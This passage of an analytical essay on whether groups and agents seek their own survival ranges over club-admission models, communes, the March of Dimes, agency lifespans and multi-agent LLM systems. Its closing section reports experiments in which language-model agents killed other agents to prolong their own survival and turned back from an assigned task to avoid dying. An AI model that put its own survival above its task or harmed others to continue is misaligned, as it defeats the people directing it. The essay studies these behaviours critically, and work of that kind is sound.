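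Control also gives an advantage at later votes, but a smaller one each time. From either starting point, there is a 13% chance that the group will be back to two As and one B at the vote after next, which removes the difference. Each vote's advantage is therefore 0.72 × 0.87, or about 0.62, of the one before. The advantages add up to about 16.

The risk of losing control therefore lowers each A's expected payoff by 0.72 × 1/3 × 16, or about 3.8. The As should admit the talented B only if she is worth at least 13.8 to each of them.

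If the talented B is worth 12 to each voter, the two As turn her down, and the board as a whole is worse off. She would bring 12 to each of the three voters and another 10 to the B already on the board, who would gain a like-minded colleague, for a total of 46. The mediocre A brings 10 to each of the two As, for a total of 20. The As would choose the talented B if she could join without getting a vote, because 12 is more than 10, so they reject her to protect their control, even though the board's work suffers.

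### When talent wins

The value that a talented B needs to reach depends on how much the As stand to lose with control. Here it is under four sets of assumptions, with a like-minded colleague always worth 10:

| Assumption | Value at which the As admit the talented B |
|---|---|
| As above | 13.8 |
| Members count the next period at 50% instead of 96% | 11.1 |
| The candidates are never equally talented | 10.0 |
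| The As expect a B majority to entrench itself | 20.0 |

People who care more about the future are more likely to entrench themselves, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that long tenure will make members take better care of an organisation. Control is valuable because candidates sometimes tie. If they never tied, and both groups chose by talent, the same person would get the place whichever group was in charge.

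The last row shows the effect of distrust. If a talented newcomer is worth 15, the As admit her only when they expect the Bs to choose by talent. Moisson and Tirole show that wherever both patterns are possible, every current member prefers the meritocracy. But meritocracy becomes impossible if even one group strongly prefers its own kind or has a long time horizon.

However, if the members of a group of friends care more about one another's company than about talent (b is larger than s), they do better overall by admitting only people similar to themselves.

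A majority may also reject talented outsiders because it can't recognise them. Moisson and Tirole give the example of econometricians, who can judge other econometricians better than they can judge development economists. Suppose the As' own candidate is mediocre and the B candidate has a one-in-three chance of being talented. If a talented colleague is worth 15, the B candidate is worth only 5 on average, so the As choose their own even if they have no interest in control. The remedy is better information, such as test scores.

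### Attempts to make the majority choose talent

Moisson and Tirole find that it can backfire when an outside authority overrules the biased decisions it notices. Even a fairly large majority can then lose control against its will, so it admits extra members of its own group as a buffer. When talent is worth only a little more than similarity, the majority refuses every outsider. Absent voters can have the same effect, because a majority of one is no longer safe if a member might be ill.

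Hiding candidates' identities only while the majority draws up a shortlist carries a similar risk, since everyone on the shortlist may turn out to belong to the minority. If the majority never learns who the candidates are, it cannot build a buffer, but it may also know less about their talent.

A quota for minority members makes control of the organisation less valuable to the majority, which may lead a bare majority to choose by talent. But the quota sometimes forces the organisation to take the less talented candidate, and a quota too small to change the majority's behaviour only lowers quality.

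In the model, the measures that work best are rewards for talent and fines for discrimination, which change what the majority wants without threatening its control. On the board of four, a bonus of 2 to each member for a talented recruit would raise her value from 12 to 14, and the As would admit her.

Some organisations recruit talented people without giving them a vote on who joins or advances. Moisson and Tirole extend their model to a large organisation where senior members decide on both hiring and promotion. The seniors hire juniors entirely by talent, but they are less likely to promote a talented junior from the minority than an equally talented one from the majority. One reason is that the majority wants to keep control. Another is that seniors spend more time with other seniors, so they care more about having similar people at that level.

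### Do real organisations behave this way?

Moisson and Tirole review evidence that mostly fits their model but doesn't isolate the desire for control. They cite Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva (2017), who found that male evaluators on scientific committees in Italy and Spain became less favourable to female candidates when a woman joined the committee. This looks like a majority defending itself, but the candidates were applying for academic posts, not seats on the committee, and the men may have been reacting to their new colleague for some other reason.

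Another case is the US Pendleton Act of 1883, which required examinations for some jobs in the largest customs districts. Moreira and Pérez (2024) found that the people hired for these jobs had better professional backgrounds, while discriminatory hiring increased in exempt jobs. Moisson and Tirole interpret this as a majority building a buffer where it still could. Another possible explanation is that politicians simply moved their favours to the jobs they could still give away.

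The model's clearest prediction is that narrow majorities discriminate more than wide ones. But this can reverse if members value each additional like-minded colleague more than the last, as when some decisions need a two-thirds majority. To test the model, researchers would need to know how members value similarity before looking at whom they admit.

### The newcomer who would change the workshop

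The Bs on the board are a threat because they would help to choose later members. A newcomer might also vote to change what the organisation does. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions and Clubs* (Sonin, Egorov and Acemoglu, 2008; final version 2012) studies groups whose current members decide who can join and how the group will make later decisions. Members who look ahead must consider what each change would lead to.

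Suppose a carpenter and a painter restore old furniture together, and an upholsterer wants to join them. With three people, the workshop could switch to making new furniture, which would suit the upholsterer best and the carpenter least. The figures show what a year under each arrangement is worth to each person.

| Arrangement | Carpenter | Painter | Upholsterer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members restore furniture | 5 | 5 | 0 |
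| Three members restore furniture | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Three members make new furniture | 3 | 8 | 9 |

The workshop decides by majority. While it has two members, both must agree to any change, but once it has three, any two are enough. If the upholsterer joins and nothing else changes, all three are better off. But the painter and the upholsterer would then outvote the carpenter and switch to new furniture.

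The carpenter can foresee this. If she admits the upholsterer, she gets 7 in the first year and 3 in every later year, instead of 5 every year. She should refuse if she values each year at more than half as much as the one before. She would happily hire him as an employee without a vote, so her objection isn't to his work.

A rule requiring unanimous agreement to change the workshop's business would solve the problem, as long as two members couldn't repeal it. The carpenter could then admit the upholsterer, and all three would be better off. Without such a rule, the painter and the upholsterer both lose something they want because they can't commit to not asking for more later.

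Sonin and colleagues give a general account of which arrangements last. If people care enough about the future, those with the power to leave an arrangement will keep it unless they prefer another one that would itself last. Both members of the two-member workshop would prefer to have three members restoring furniture, but that arrangement would not last, so they keep the one they have.

Surprisingly, a further danger that threatens only the painter can remove the carpenter's reason to refuse the upholsterer. Suppose a workshop making new furniture would have little need for a painter. The carpenter and the upholsterer would then vote to expel her, leaving the carpenter with 4, the upholsterer with 10 and the painter with 2. If the painter sees this coming, she will vote against new furniture, because she would rather keep her 7. The carpenter can therefore safely admit the upholsterer.

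The same reasoning applies to larger societies. Moisson and Tirole describe work in which a ruling elite may refuse to grant rights to other citizens, even when doing so would benefit it at first, because it fears losing control later. They also describe a model by Barbera, Maschler and Shalev (2001) in which any member of a club can bring in a candidate without the others' consent. A member may decline to bring in a friend because the friend could then bring in the member's enemies.

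The carpenter's refusal resembles the chess robot's refusal to care about checkers, because both preserve the current goal. But the refusal serves both the workshop's goal and the carpenter's own interest, so the test of a newcomer without a vote shows only that she cares about control, not which of the two she wants it for. To find out, we would need a case where they conflict, such as an upholsterer who would vote to keep restoring furniture but also to cut her share of the income. If she refused him too, she would be protecting her own interest.

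### Strange rules that keep out free riders

Some groups worry less about how a newcomer will vote than about whether she will contribute. Contributions such as enthusiasm are hard to check directly. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, argues that this difficulty explains why religions with odd and apparently wasteful demands can thrive, even if their members are perfectly rational.

He treats a religion as an unusual club good. A congregation is better for everyone when more people sing, whereas a pool gets a little worse for the others with each additional swimmer. Members who come for the company and contribute nothing spoil the congregation, but demands such as distinctive clothing or a ban on alcohol can keep them away.

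Suppose life in a commune is worth 10 to each member if everyone works hard, but only 6 if half of them shirk. The commune is considering a ban on trips to town. The ban would lower that value by 2 for a hard worker, who seldom goes to town, and by 11 for a shirker, who plans to spend most of her time there.

| | Hard worker | Shirker |
|---|---|---|
| No ban, and both kinds join | 6 | 6 |
| Ban, and only hard workers join | 8 | 0 (−1 if she joined) |

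The ban produces nothing, yet hard workers are better off with it. They would do even better if they could identify shirkers before admitting them, since they would then get the full 10. The ban also has to hurt shirkers more than hard workers. If it took 2 from everyone, both kinds would still join, and each person would get 4.

Such demands can also change the behaviour of people who join. A member who can't go to town has fewer ways to spend her time besides helping the commune. A laboratory experiment described on Oxford University Press's blog (2013) tested both effects in a non-religious setting. Subjects could choose which group to enter and whether to keep their money or contribute it to the group, where it multiplied and benefited everyone. In "high sacrifice" groups, each dollar a subject kept paid out only 55 cents. The experimenters found that free riders tended to avoid these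 groups and that the sacrifice encouraged people inside them to contribute.

In the earlier example, where ten people can each give $3 to bring every member $1, the same rate would make keeping the $3 worth only $1.65. A member would then contribute if she valued a benefit to someone else at about 7% of a benefit to herself, instead of 22%.

However, the payoffs alone don't guarantee this sorting. An entirely selfish person who joined nine contributors and kept her money would get $10.65, compared with $3 in a group where nobody contributed. To make her contribute, the group would have to cut the value of kept money below a third. The experiment suggests that milder sacrifices can discourage real free riders, who may not expect everyone else to contribute.

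### Eighty-three communes

In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Sosis and Bressler examined whether demanding sacrifices from members affected how long 83 nineteenth-century American communes lasted. They treated longevity as a sign of cooperation because a commune depends on shared labour and can't survive for long if most of its members leave the work to others.

For each commune, they recorded the rituals it imposed on its members and its constraints on such things as food, alcohol, dress, possessions and contact with outsiders. They then asked whether the more demanding communes lasted longer, and whether this depended on religion.

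Sosis and Bressler found that religious communes generally outlasted secular ones and made more demands of their members. Religious communes that demanded more also tended to last longer, but there was no such relationship among secular communes.

This only partly supports Iannaccone. His analysis doesn't assume any special motive for religious activity, so a ban on alcohol should discourage shirkers from joining a socialist commune as well as a Christian one. The secular communes may have made too few demands, or failed too quickly, for a relationship to show. But we would also expect this difference if demanding sacrifices from members worked mainly in combination with belief. A believer may regard a fast as a duty to God, whereas a secular member can question its purpose and stop if she finds no good reason for it.

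Sacrifices might also persuade people. A newcomer who sees existing members give up meat or money has reason to think that they mean what they say, and may come to share their beliefs. On this account, the group's demands change what members want after they join. Both screening and persuasion would give a group more committed members, but screening helps only if there are enough committed people to recruit.

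Other explanations don't depend on the demands. A commune that lasted for fifty years had more time to adopt rules, and left more records, than one that collapsed after two. German-speaking immigrants founded some of the best-known religious communes, including the Harmony Society and Amana. Their members shared a language and a history before they shared any property, and may have found it harder to make a living elsewhere. Their common background and lack of alternatives could each have made these communes last longer, whether or not their rules kept out free riders.

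### What modern communes add

Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, used Fellowship for Intentional Community data on 454 modern American communes to study which of those that existed in 1995 survived. They point out that earlier research typically compared survival with religion alone. When they controlled for other differences between communes, religion had no significant direct effect on survival, but a commune's population, its age and whether it owned its land did affect its chances.

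This finding concerns only religion's direct effect. If religion helps a commune attract members or buy land, an analysis that holds population and land ownership fixed will miss that part of its effect. Age raises a similar difficulty, since the communes in the data had already survived until 1995, and those with the most free riders may have disappeared before then. Iannaccone's argument is also about the sacrifices groups demand of their members, whereas Bader and colleagues tested the effect of religion. Their results weaken the claim that religion as such keeps communes going, but don't settle whether strict rules do.

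Owning land may also help hold a group together. A commune that owns its land doesn't need a landlord to renew its lease, and members who have worked on the buildings may be reluctant to leave. These advantages come from having resources, and could keep a commune going even if it was careless about whom it admitted.

### Who bears the cost

A shirker would burden a commune even if she had no vote. Hard workers who keep her out therefore have a reason unrelated to control, unlike the As on the board, and the commune does its work better without her. Iannaccone's theory describes a kind of selection that can serve a group's goal, provided the demands on members don't also drive away too many people who would have worked.

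The same demands can still protect the current leaders. A ban on contact with outsiders stops shirkers from taking trips to town, but it also makes it harder for anyone to hear criticism of the leaders or find somewhere else to live. One sign of whether the demands protect leaders in this way is whether the leaders follow the rules themselves. A founder who exempts himself can use the rules to learn who is obedient without giving up the property and comforts he asks others to give up.

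A rule that keeps out half-hearted members can also damage the group. The Shakers, a Christian sect whose communes were among the longest-lived in America, required celibacy. Few people would have accepted that just to get free meals. But it also left the Shakers without children of their own to raise in the faith, so they depended on converts and adopted children to replace members who died or left.

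## Human organisations that outlast their goals

In the original argument, an agent resists being switched off because it still has a goal to achieve. A chess robot whose only goal is to win one particular tournament has reason to stay on until it wins. Afterwards it has no reason to resist being unplugged, because survival was only a means to winning. An agent that valued survival for its own sake would resist just as hard after the tournament as before.

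Most goals are never completed, so we rarely see whether an agent values survival in itself or only as a means to its goal. But some organisations complete the task they were set up for. If a group protects its existence only for the sake of its goal, it should then be willing to close.

### The foundation that beat polio

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. It later took the name March of Dimes from its fundraising slogan. Basil O'Connor, a close associate of Roosevelt, led it for more than three decades. According to the March of Dimes's own history, the foundation had 3,100 local chapters by the early 1950s, and volunteers did almost all their work.

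The foundation gave a grant to Jonas Salk, who developed a vaccine. A 1954 trial involved 1.8 million schoolchildren, and the government licensed the vaccine on 12 April 1955. New cases then fell from tens of thousands a year to a handful.

On the day of the announcement, O'Connor was already answering questions about what the foundation would do next. Mary Lasker, a campaigner for medical research, recalled in a Columbia University oral history that he called mental health the greatest single problem facing Americans and said the foundation might turn to it. She urged him to, but he chose arthritis and birth defects, and she never learned why. He announced the new mission of preventing birth defects on 22 July 1958.

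The organisation's history presents this as a continuation of its work on disabilities that appear in childhood, and mentions careful study and opinion polls. It adds that O'Connor had been preparing the move for five years, which would mean he began in about 1953, before the vaccine trial. Arizona State University's account emphasises money. Donations for polio shrank after the vaccine arrived, leaving the chapters short of funds. Both accounts could be right, since O'Connor may have planned for a new mission early and acted when the money began to run out.

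The sociologist David Sills published *The Volunteers*, a study of the foundation, in 1957, after the polio vaccine was introduced but before the foundation adopted its new mission. According to e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, he wanted to know what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion after they have done their job. Sills expected the foundation to find another goal, partly because its volunteers had come to value the organisation as well as the fight against polio.

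### Why keep going?

The goal of beating polio can't explain why the charity started working on birth defects. Patients still needed care and children still needed vaccinating, but those needs were a reason to keep a smaller polio charity.

One possible explanation is that polio was never the final goal. If O'Connor and his colleagues wanted children to be healthy, beating polio and preventing birth defects were both sub-goals. The chapters would have been useful for almost any health campaign and expensive to rebuild, so keeping them was a sensible means to the broader goal. The fields O'Connor considered fit this explanation loosely, since they were all health problems. But they had little else in common, which suggests that he was partly looking for a cause to suit the organisation. The opinion polls don't settle the matter, because a charity that cared only about health would also want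 to know which causes people would fund.

A better test would be an offer to merge. Suppose the chapters could raise $20 million a year for work on birth defects under the foundation, or $25 million under another charity. Leaders who cared only about children's health should hand the chapters over, just as the weaker of two AIs with the same goal may have reason to leave the work to the stronger. Refusing would show that they valued the foundation's independence for some other reason. We can't infer from O'Connor's choice of a new cause how he would have responded to such an offer.

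The foundation may also have lasted because of what it gave the people in it. Its paid staff had jobs to lose, and its volunteers may have wanted company, respect in their towns or something useful to do. If so, many members' own reasons for keeping the foundation going were enough to sustain it, whether or not the foundation itself valued its survival.

Even a foundation that cared only about polio could have had a less obvious reason to plan for work after polio was beaten. Suppose a manager values each year in her job at 10 and can help to finish the work in either three years or five. If the organisation will close when the work is done, she loses 20 by finishing early. If it will find her something else to do, she loses nothing. A promise of future work would therefore have made the staff more willing to finish the job. But once polio was beaten, keeping that promise no longer served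 the polio goal, so whoever kept it must also have cared about something else, such as the staff or the foundation's reputation.

The new mission also seems to contradict goal preservation, but the foundation gave up little by replacing its old goal, which was nearly complete. If the chess robot agreed to play only checkers so that nobody would unplug it, it would survive but lose its reason to survive. If it had already won its only tournament, it would have no reason to either refuse a new goal or seek one.

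The foundation's later goals are much harder to complete. In the 1970s it broadened its work to healthy pregnancies. In 2003 it began a campaign to cut the rate of premature births by at least 15% by 2010, and when the rate kept rising, it extended the campaign to 2020. An organisation with goals like these nearly always has an instrumental reason to survive, so its survival is no longer much evidence of what it values.

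### A party that would not risk itself

The conflict with goal preservation is sharper when an organisation gives up a goal it has not achieved. The sociologist Robert Michels thought this was happening to the German Social Democrats, his former party, and described it in *Political Parties* (1911).

The party's stated aim was to replace capitalism with socialism. By the time Michels wrote, it had hundreds of thousands of members, as well as newspapers, funds and a large paid staff. The state had banned its organisations from 1878 to 1890 and might do so again. Michels argued that its leaders had therefore become wary of anything that might provoke the government, such as a mass strike. Protecting the organisation now limited what its members could attempt in order to change society.

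Michels attributed much of this to the officials' own interests. A worker who became an editor or a party secretary depended on the party for a career. Ordinary members relied on the officials' experience and seldom replaced them. He concluded that every large organisation ends up under the control of a few leaders, and called this the iron law of oligarchy.

But caution can also serve a party's goal. A banned party would have found it hard to bring about socialism, and this one was growing, winning about a third of the vote in 1912. To tell the two motives apart, we would need to know whether the leaders would ever have risked the party for socialism. Suppose that patience gives the party a 30% chance of achieving socialism, while a strike gives it a 40% chance but will destroy the party if it fails. Leaders who value the party only as a means should call the strike, because the 40% already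 reflects the risk of destruction. If they decline, they want the party to survive for some further reason, perhaps their own careers.

Nobody in 1911 could have known these probabilities. In August 1914 the party's members of parliament voted to fund the war. Michels saw the vote as confirming his view, since voting against the funding could have led the government to suppress the party. But many Social Democrats also sincerely believed that Germany had to defend itself against Russia. Michels plausibly explains how a means can become an end, but he was a disappointed former member writing about one party.

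### How often government agencies end

Both of these organisations are well known partly because they lasted. The March of Dimes has its own archives and an archivist to write its history, which a polio charity that closed in 1955 would not have. Judging only from organisations that lasted would be survivorship bias, so we also need to count the ones that ended.

Political scientists have tried to measure how often US government agencies end. Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. He found that only 15% of the 1923 agencies had gone, according to Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by 1997. Lewis gives this as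 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, which is also the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

Boin and colleagues did a similar count of 63 New Deal organisations created in Roosevelt's first term, and found that 16 still existed in 2007. *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) covered 142 independent agencies. The table gives the rough yearly rate at which agencies ended in each study. For all but Kaufman's, this is the number of agencies that ended divided by the total number of years the researchers observed them.

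| Study | Agencies | Share that ended | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | Those in cabinet departments in 1923, followed to 1973 | 15% | 0.3% |
| Lewis | 426 created from 1946 to 1997 | 59% | 3.8% |
| Boin and colleagues, New Deal | 63 created from 1933 to 1936, followed to 2007 | 75% | 2.5% |
| Boin and colleagues, independent agencies | 142 listed between 1933 and 2011 | 52% | 1.5% |

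Lewis's yearly rate is more than ten times Kaufman's, and most of the likely reasons concern how they chose their agencies. Kaufman compared a list from 1923 with one from 1973, so he missed every agency that was created and closed between those years. Suppose there were 100 agencies in 1923, of which 15 closed by 1973, and the government later created another 100, of which 50 closed by 1973. Then 65 of the 200 closed, or about 33%. But someone with only the two lists would see 150 agencies and 15 closures, or 10%. Kaufman acknowledged a bias "heavily in favor of continuity".

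His agencies were also older, whereas Lewis's sample began with new agencies, which are more likely to fail. In addition, his agencies belonged to cabinet departments, and many did basic work that any government needs.

The definition of an ending matters as well. Lewis counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff and some of its work carried on, but not if it only changed its name or moved whole into a larger agency. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining work to a new board in the Department of Transportation. Much of what mattered about the commission survived for anyone who cared only about getting the work done.

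Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Organizational Demography*, reviewed studies of this kind and found that on average 54% of public organisations ended in the period studied, or about 1.5% a year. They note that some researchers count an organisation as ended only if it no longer exists in any form, while others count even a change of name. Someone who took the second view could say that the polio foundation ended in 1958 and a birth defects charity replaced it. The same would follow if a group's goal is part of what makes it that group, because it then couldn't survive by changing its goal.

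### What an agency's long life can tell us

A group that lasts a long time hasn't necessarily tried to. Many of the New Deal organisations closed within 20 years, after which closures became much rarer. This pattern can appear even if none of the survivors learned to protect themselves. Suppose half of all new agencies have a 10% risk of closing each year and the other half have a 1% risk. The average risk starts at 5.5%. After 20 years most of the higher-risk agencies have closed, and the average risk among those that remain is about 2.2%, even though each agency's own risk has stayed the same.

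A government agency's lifespan depends partly on the politicians who can close it. Lewis found that the risk of closure was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, point out that closing an agency can't be undone and that a replacement is expensive. An agency can therefore last because politicians hesitate, even if its staff do nothing to defend it. An agency may also fight hard to survive and still be closed.

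The New Deal organisations give some support to the idea that agencies end when their work does. The eight that provided relief during the Depression lasted 8.1 years on average, and the rest lasted 31.3. Political opponents of the New Deal can't have closed most of the organisations that ended, because 83% of those endings came under a Democratic president and Congress. But the Federal Helium Reserve, which the government set up in the 1920s to supply its airships, was still operating in 1995.

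There is more direct evidence that organisations can survive without advancing their goals. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classified international economic organisations by whether they were doing anything about their official purposes. About 52% were alive and functioning, about 10% were essentially dead, and nearly 38% were "zombies", which kept operating without making progress towards those purposes. A zombie may survive because it benefits its staff, or because its member states haven't bothered to close it.

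### Does a new mission help an organisation survive?

If organisations change their goals to survive, we might expect those that do to last longer. Boin and colleagues (2016) tested this using the mission statements of the 142 independent agencies. Forty-two agencies never changed their statements, while 13 changed them at least 20 times.

Changing the mission had no statistically significant overall effect on survival, but the timing seemed to matter. In one version of the analysis, agencies that changed their mission a year before a new law affected them had more than seven times the usual risk of closing. Those that changed it two years after one had a much lower risk. Boin and colleagues conclude that agencies do best when they wait for lawmakers to act and then follow them.

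This doesn't prove that early changes make closure more likely, because an agency that is losing support may rewrite its mission to try to save itself and then close anyway. The loss of support would then explain both the change and the closure. Early changes were also rare, occurring in only about 50 of the 4,885 yearly records.

The study covers only government agencies, so it is a poor guide to the March of Dimes. A charity answers to its donors, who may welcome a new cause that lawmakers would consider outside an agency's responsibilities.

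### Organisations that closed when they had finished

Founders can plan for an organisation to end. Some agencies begin with a sunset clause, which sets a date or condition for closing, such as reaching a specific goal. In the 2016 study, agencies with such clauses had about two and a half times the usual risk of closing. Lewis's example of a temporary agency is the Resolution Trust Corporation, which Congress created in 1989 to deal with failed savings institutions and sell their assets. It closed at the end of 1995 and passed what remained to another agency. An organisation can therefore stop when its main job is done, but Congress had set the deadline, so the case is weak evidence of what the corporation's staff would have chosen.

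Freedom to Marry is a better comparison with the polio foundation because no law required it to stop. The lawyer Evan Wolfson founded it in 2003 to win marriage rights for same-sex couples across the United States. The Supreme Court recognised those rights in June 2015, and the organisation closed early in 2016. It could have used its donors and experience for a related cause, as O'Connor did, but it left its lessons and records for other campaigns to use.

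Freedom to Marry also had fewer reasons to continue. It was a small professional campaign without thousands of volunteer chapters, and its supporters could join other groups already working on related causes.

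## Experiments on teams of language-model agents

Researchers can run a team of AI agents many times, changing one thing at a time, to test what causes its behavior. The history of a charity seldom shows why it kept going, because nobody can repeat that history with different staff. Each agent in these experiments is a language model with instructions, and often with tools such as web search.

An agent that tries to survive may not have worked out that survival would help it reach a goal. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people trying to survive and staying loyal to their friends. Developers then train the models to be helpful and follow instructions. An agent may therefore be imitating behavior from that writing, following what it takes to be the prompt's instructions, or helping another agent as it would help a user.

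### Teams that score their own members

*A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration* (2023) introduced DyLAN, an early system in which agents' ratings of one another determine who stays on the team. Several agents attempt a task over a few rounds, and in each new round they rate the answers from the round before. The system then assigns credit, working backwards from the final round. For each rating its answer received, an agent gets credit equal to the rating multiplied by the rater's own credit in the later round. An agent's importance score is its total credit over all rounds, and the agents with the highest scores form the new team.

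Suppose three agents work for two rounds and their final answers earn equal credit. The first three rows show how they rate one another's first answers.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from agent 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Rating from agent 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Rating from agent 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Credit for the first answer | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Credit for the final answer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
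| Importance score | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

If the team were cut to two, agents 1 and 2 would stay. This resembles co-optation, except that the agents have no stake in future votes. They rate one another because the designers told them to, and the designers also decide how many stay.

On one set of questions, DyLAN scored 70.5%, 4.1 percentage points above the baseline. A method in which agents debate their answers scored 69.3%, so DyLAN's advantage over debate was mainly that it made fewer calls to a model, about 4.4 per question compared with 12. On a test of how many problems a system solves at the first attempt, DyLAN scored 82.9%, 9.7 points above the baseline. These gains come from the whole system, so they don't show how much selection contributed.

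### A selector that learns from results

Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, used a separate model, the orchestrator, to choose which agent acts at each step, based on the work so far. The agents differ in their underlying model, their tools and their way of reasoning, such as criticising an answer or breaking a task into parts. One agent's only function is to end the task.

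After each task, a training algorithm adjusts the orchestrator according to a reward, which is roughly:

reward = quality of the answer − λ × computing cost of the steps

A correct answer to a question has a quality of 1 and a wrong one 0, while open-ended tasks get a score in between. Dang and colleagues set λ, the weight on computing use, to 0.1. If a correct answer used 2 units of computing, the reward would be 0.8. If an extra agent raised that to 5 units without changing the answer, the reward would fall to 0.5, and the orchestrator would learn to leave that agent out.

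The system was tested on four kinds of task. The table gives scores out of 100 before and after training for two teams of small models. One team mixed several models, and every agent in the other used Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Mixed models | One model throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Hard arithmetic | 56.0 → 54.0 | 24.7 → 48.0 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 57.0 → 63.0 | 45.0 → 52.0 |
| Writing software | 66.5 → 62.7 | 69.8 → 72.5 |
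| Linking unrelated concepts in a sentence | 71.4 → 73.3 | 63.2 → 73.4 |
| Average | 62.7 → 63.2 | 50.7 → 61.5 |

Training raised the mixed team's average by only half a point, and its scores fell on two of the four tasks. The single-model team gained almost 11 points. Its orchestrator couldn't bring in a more capable model, so the gain came from choosing better reasoning methods and tools, which is more like reassigning staff than hiring. A mixed team of large models improved from 68.9 to 77.3 on average.

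Adding agents did not by itself raise scores. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 42.1 alone and 28.6 in MacNet, which arranges copies of it in a fixed network. EvoAgent, which redesigns a team by generating variations and keeping the better ones, averaged 39.8 with the same model. Dang and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves, and the rival systems might have done better with other settings. Still, the results give the usefulness claim qualified support, since choosing who works on a task often helps, though by an amount that varies widely with the team and the task.

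These results do not support the pursuit claim, because Dang and colleagues chose the reward. During training, the large-model teams came to use fewer agents, while the small-model teams stayed about the same size and saved money by using cheaper ones. Dang and colleagues note that without the cost of computing in the reward, the system would return to being a large team. The tendency to shed members therefore came from λ, the weight on that cost. Role-play and imitation of human writing explain little of it, since the training would favour the same choices whatever the agents wrote about themselves.

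*Holos* (2026) lists several later systems that learn to choose agents, their roles and how they work together. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) proposes a design that would also consider how much the system trusts an agent and how past collaborations went, and would replace agents that fail during a task. These systems, too, select agents because people designed them to.

Researchers could test the pursuit claim by giving a team an unrelated goal and the power to replace its members, without suggesting that it use this power. They could then see whether the team replaced members more often when poor work threatened its goal.

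### Two agents and not enough energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) studied survival in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple programmed agents gather sugar to stay alive. Their language-model agents live on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses 1 unit of energy per turn if it stays put and 2 if it moves, gains 50 when it finds an energy source, and dies if it runs out. The prompt contains these rules and a list of possible actions, including sharing energy, reproducing, and killing another agent to take its energy, but it doesn't give the agent a goal.

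When energy was plentiful, agents based on GPT-4o-mini reproduced so often that their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that this reflects an intrinsic drive to reproduce. But the agents had only a few actions to choose from and nothing else to do, so they may simply have tried the actions available.

To study scarcity, the researchers placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources anywhere. They tested eight models with the default prompt, and again with an added sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. The table shows the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared.

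| Model | Attacked, default | Attacked, "game" | Shared, default | Shared, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There was no energy to find, so an attack could only delay death. But the agents could see only a five-by-five area and may have hoped to find energy further away. Killing a neighbour would let an agent search for about twice as long. In many trials the two agents searched together until both died.

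Masumori and Ikegami do not state how many trials they ran for each condition, but all the rates are multiples of one-sixth, which is consistent with six trials. If they ran six, GPT-4o attacked in five with the default prompt and in one with the added sentence. A gap that large would appear by chance about 8% of the time even if the sentence made no difference. The results are therefore better evidence that some models will attack in this situation than of how often they do.

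### Survival instinct or survival story?

GPT-4o mostly stopped attacking when it was told that the situation was a game. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its attacks may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct, but role-play explains the drop at least as well. The rules about death were the same in both versions, so an agent that wanted to stay in the simulation had the same reason to attack. The game version changed the kind of story the prompt seemed to belong to. Role-play explains Gemini-2.5-Pro's behavior less well, because it attacked in half the trials with or without being told it was a game.

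The prompt also made it easy for the agents to write a survival story. On every turn, it included an instruction to describe their thoughts and feelings and a space to name an agent to attack. One agent announced an attack and added "No hard feelings", as a film character might. The word "kill" doesn't seem to have caused this behavior, since milder wording gave similar results in preliminary tests.

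The agents in the scarcity trials had no assigned goal, so the trials can't show that agents seek survival as a means to their goals. Masumori and Ikegami think the models picked up survival-oriented reasoning from human writing. That would explain why an agent with no assigned goal might still try to stay alive, which doesn't follow from the original argument for instrumental convergence.

In another experiment, the researchers did give agents a goal, which was to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. In the other version, agents had to cross a poison zone, and the prompt warned them that they would die soon after stepping on it. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude-3.5-Haiku complied only 33% of the time in this version. Gemini-2.5-Flash complied 83% of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude-Sonnet-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro still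 complied every time. GPT-4o-mini went from 50% to 33%, which could be a difference of one trial.

An agent whose only final goal was to collect the treasure should cross the poison whenever it expected to reach the treasure before dying. Such an agent needs to survive only until it succeeds, like the chess robot whose only goal is to win one tournament. The agents that turned back either valued survival for some other reason or didn't expect to succeed. Even the three models that always complied advanced only about half as far as on the safe route, so the poison may have killed them on the way, and if the treasure was out of reach, an agent lost nothing by turning back.

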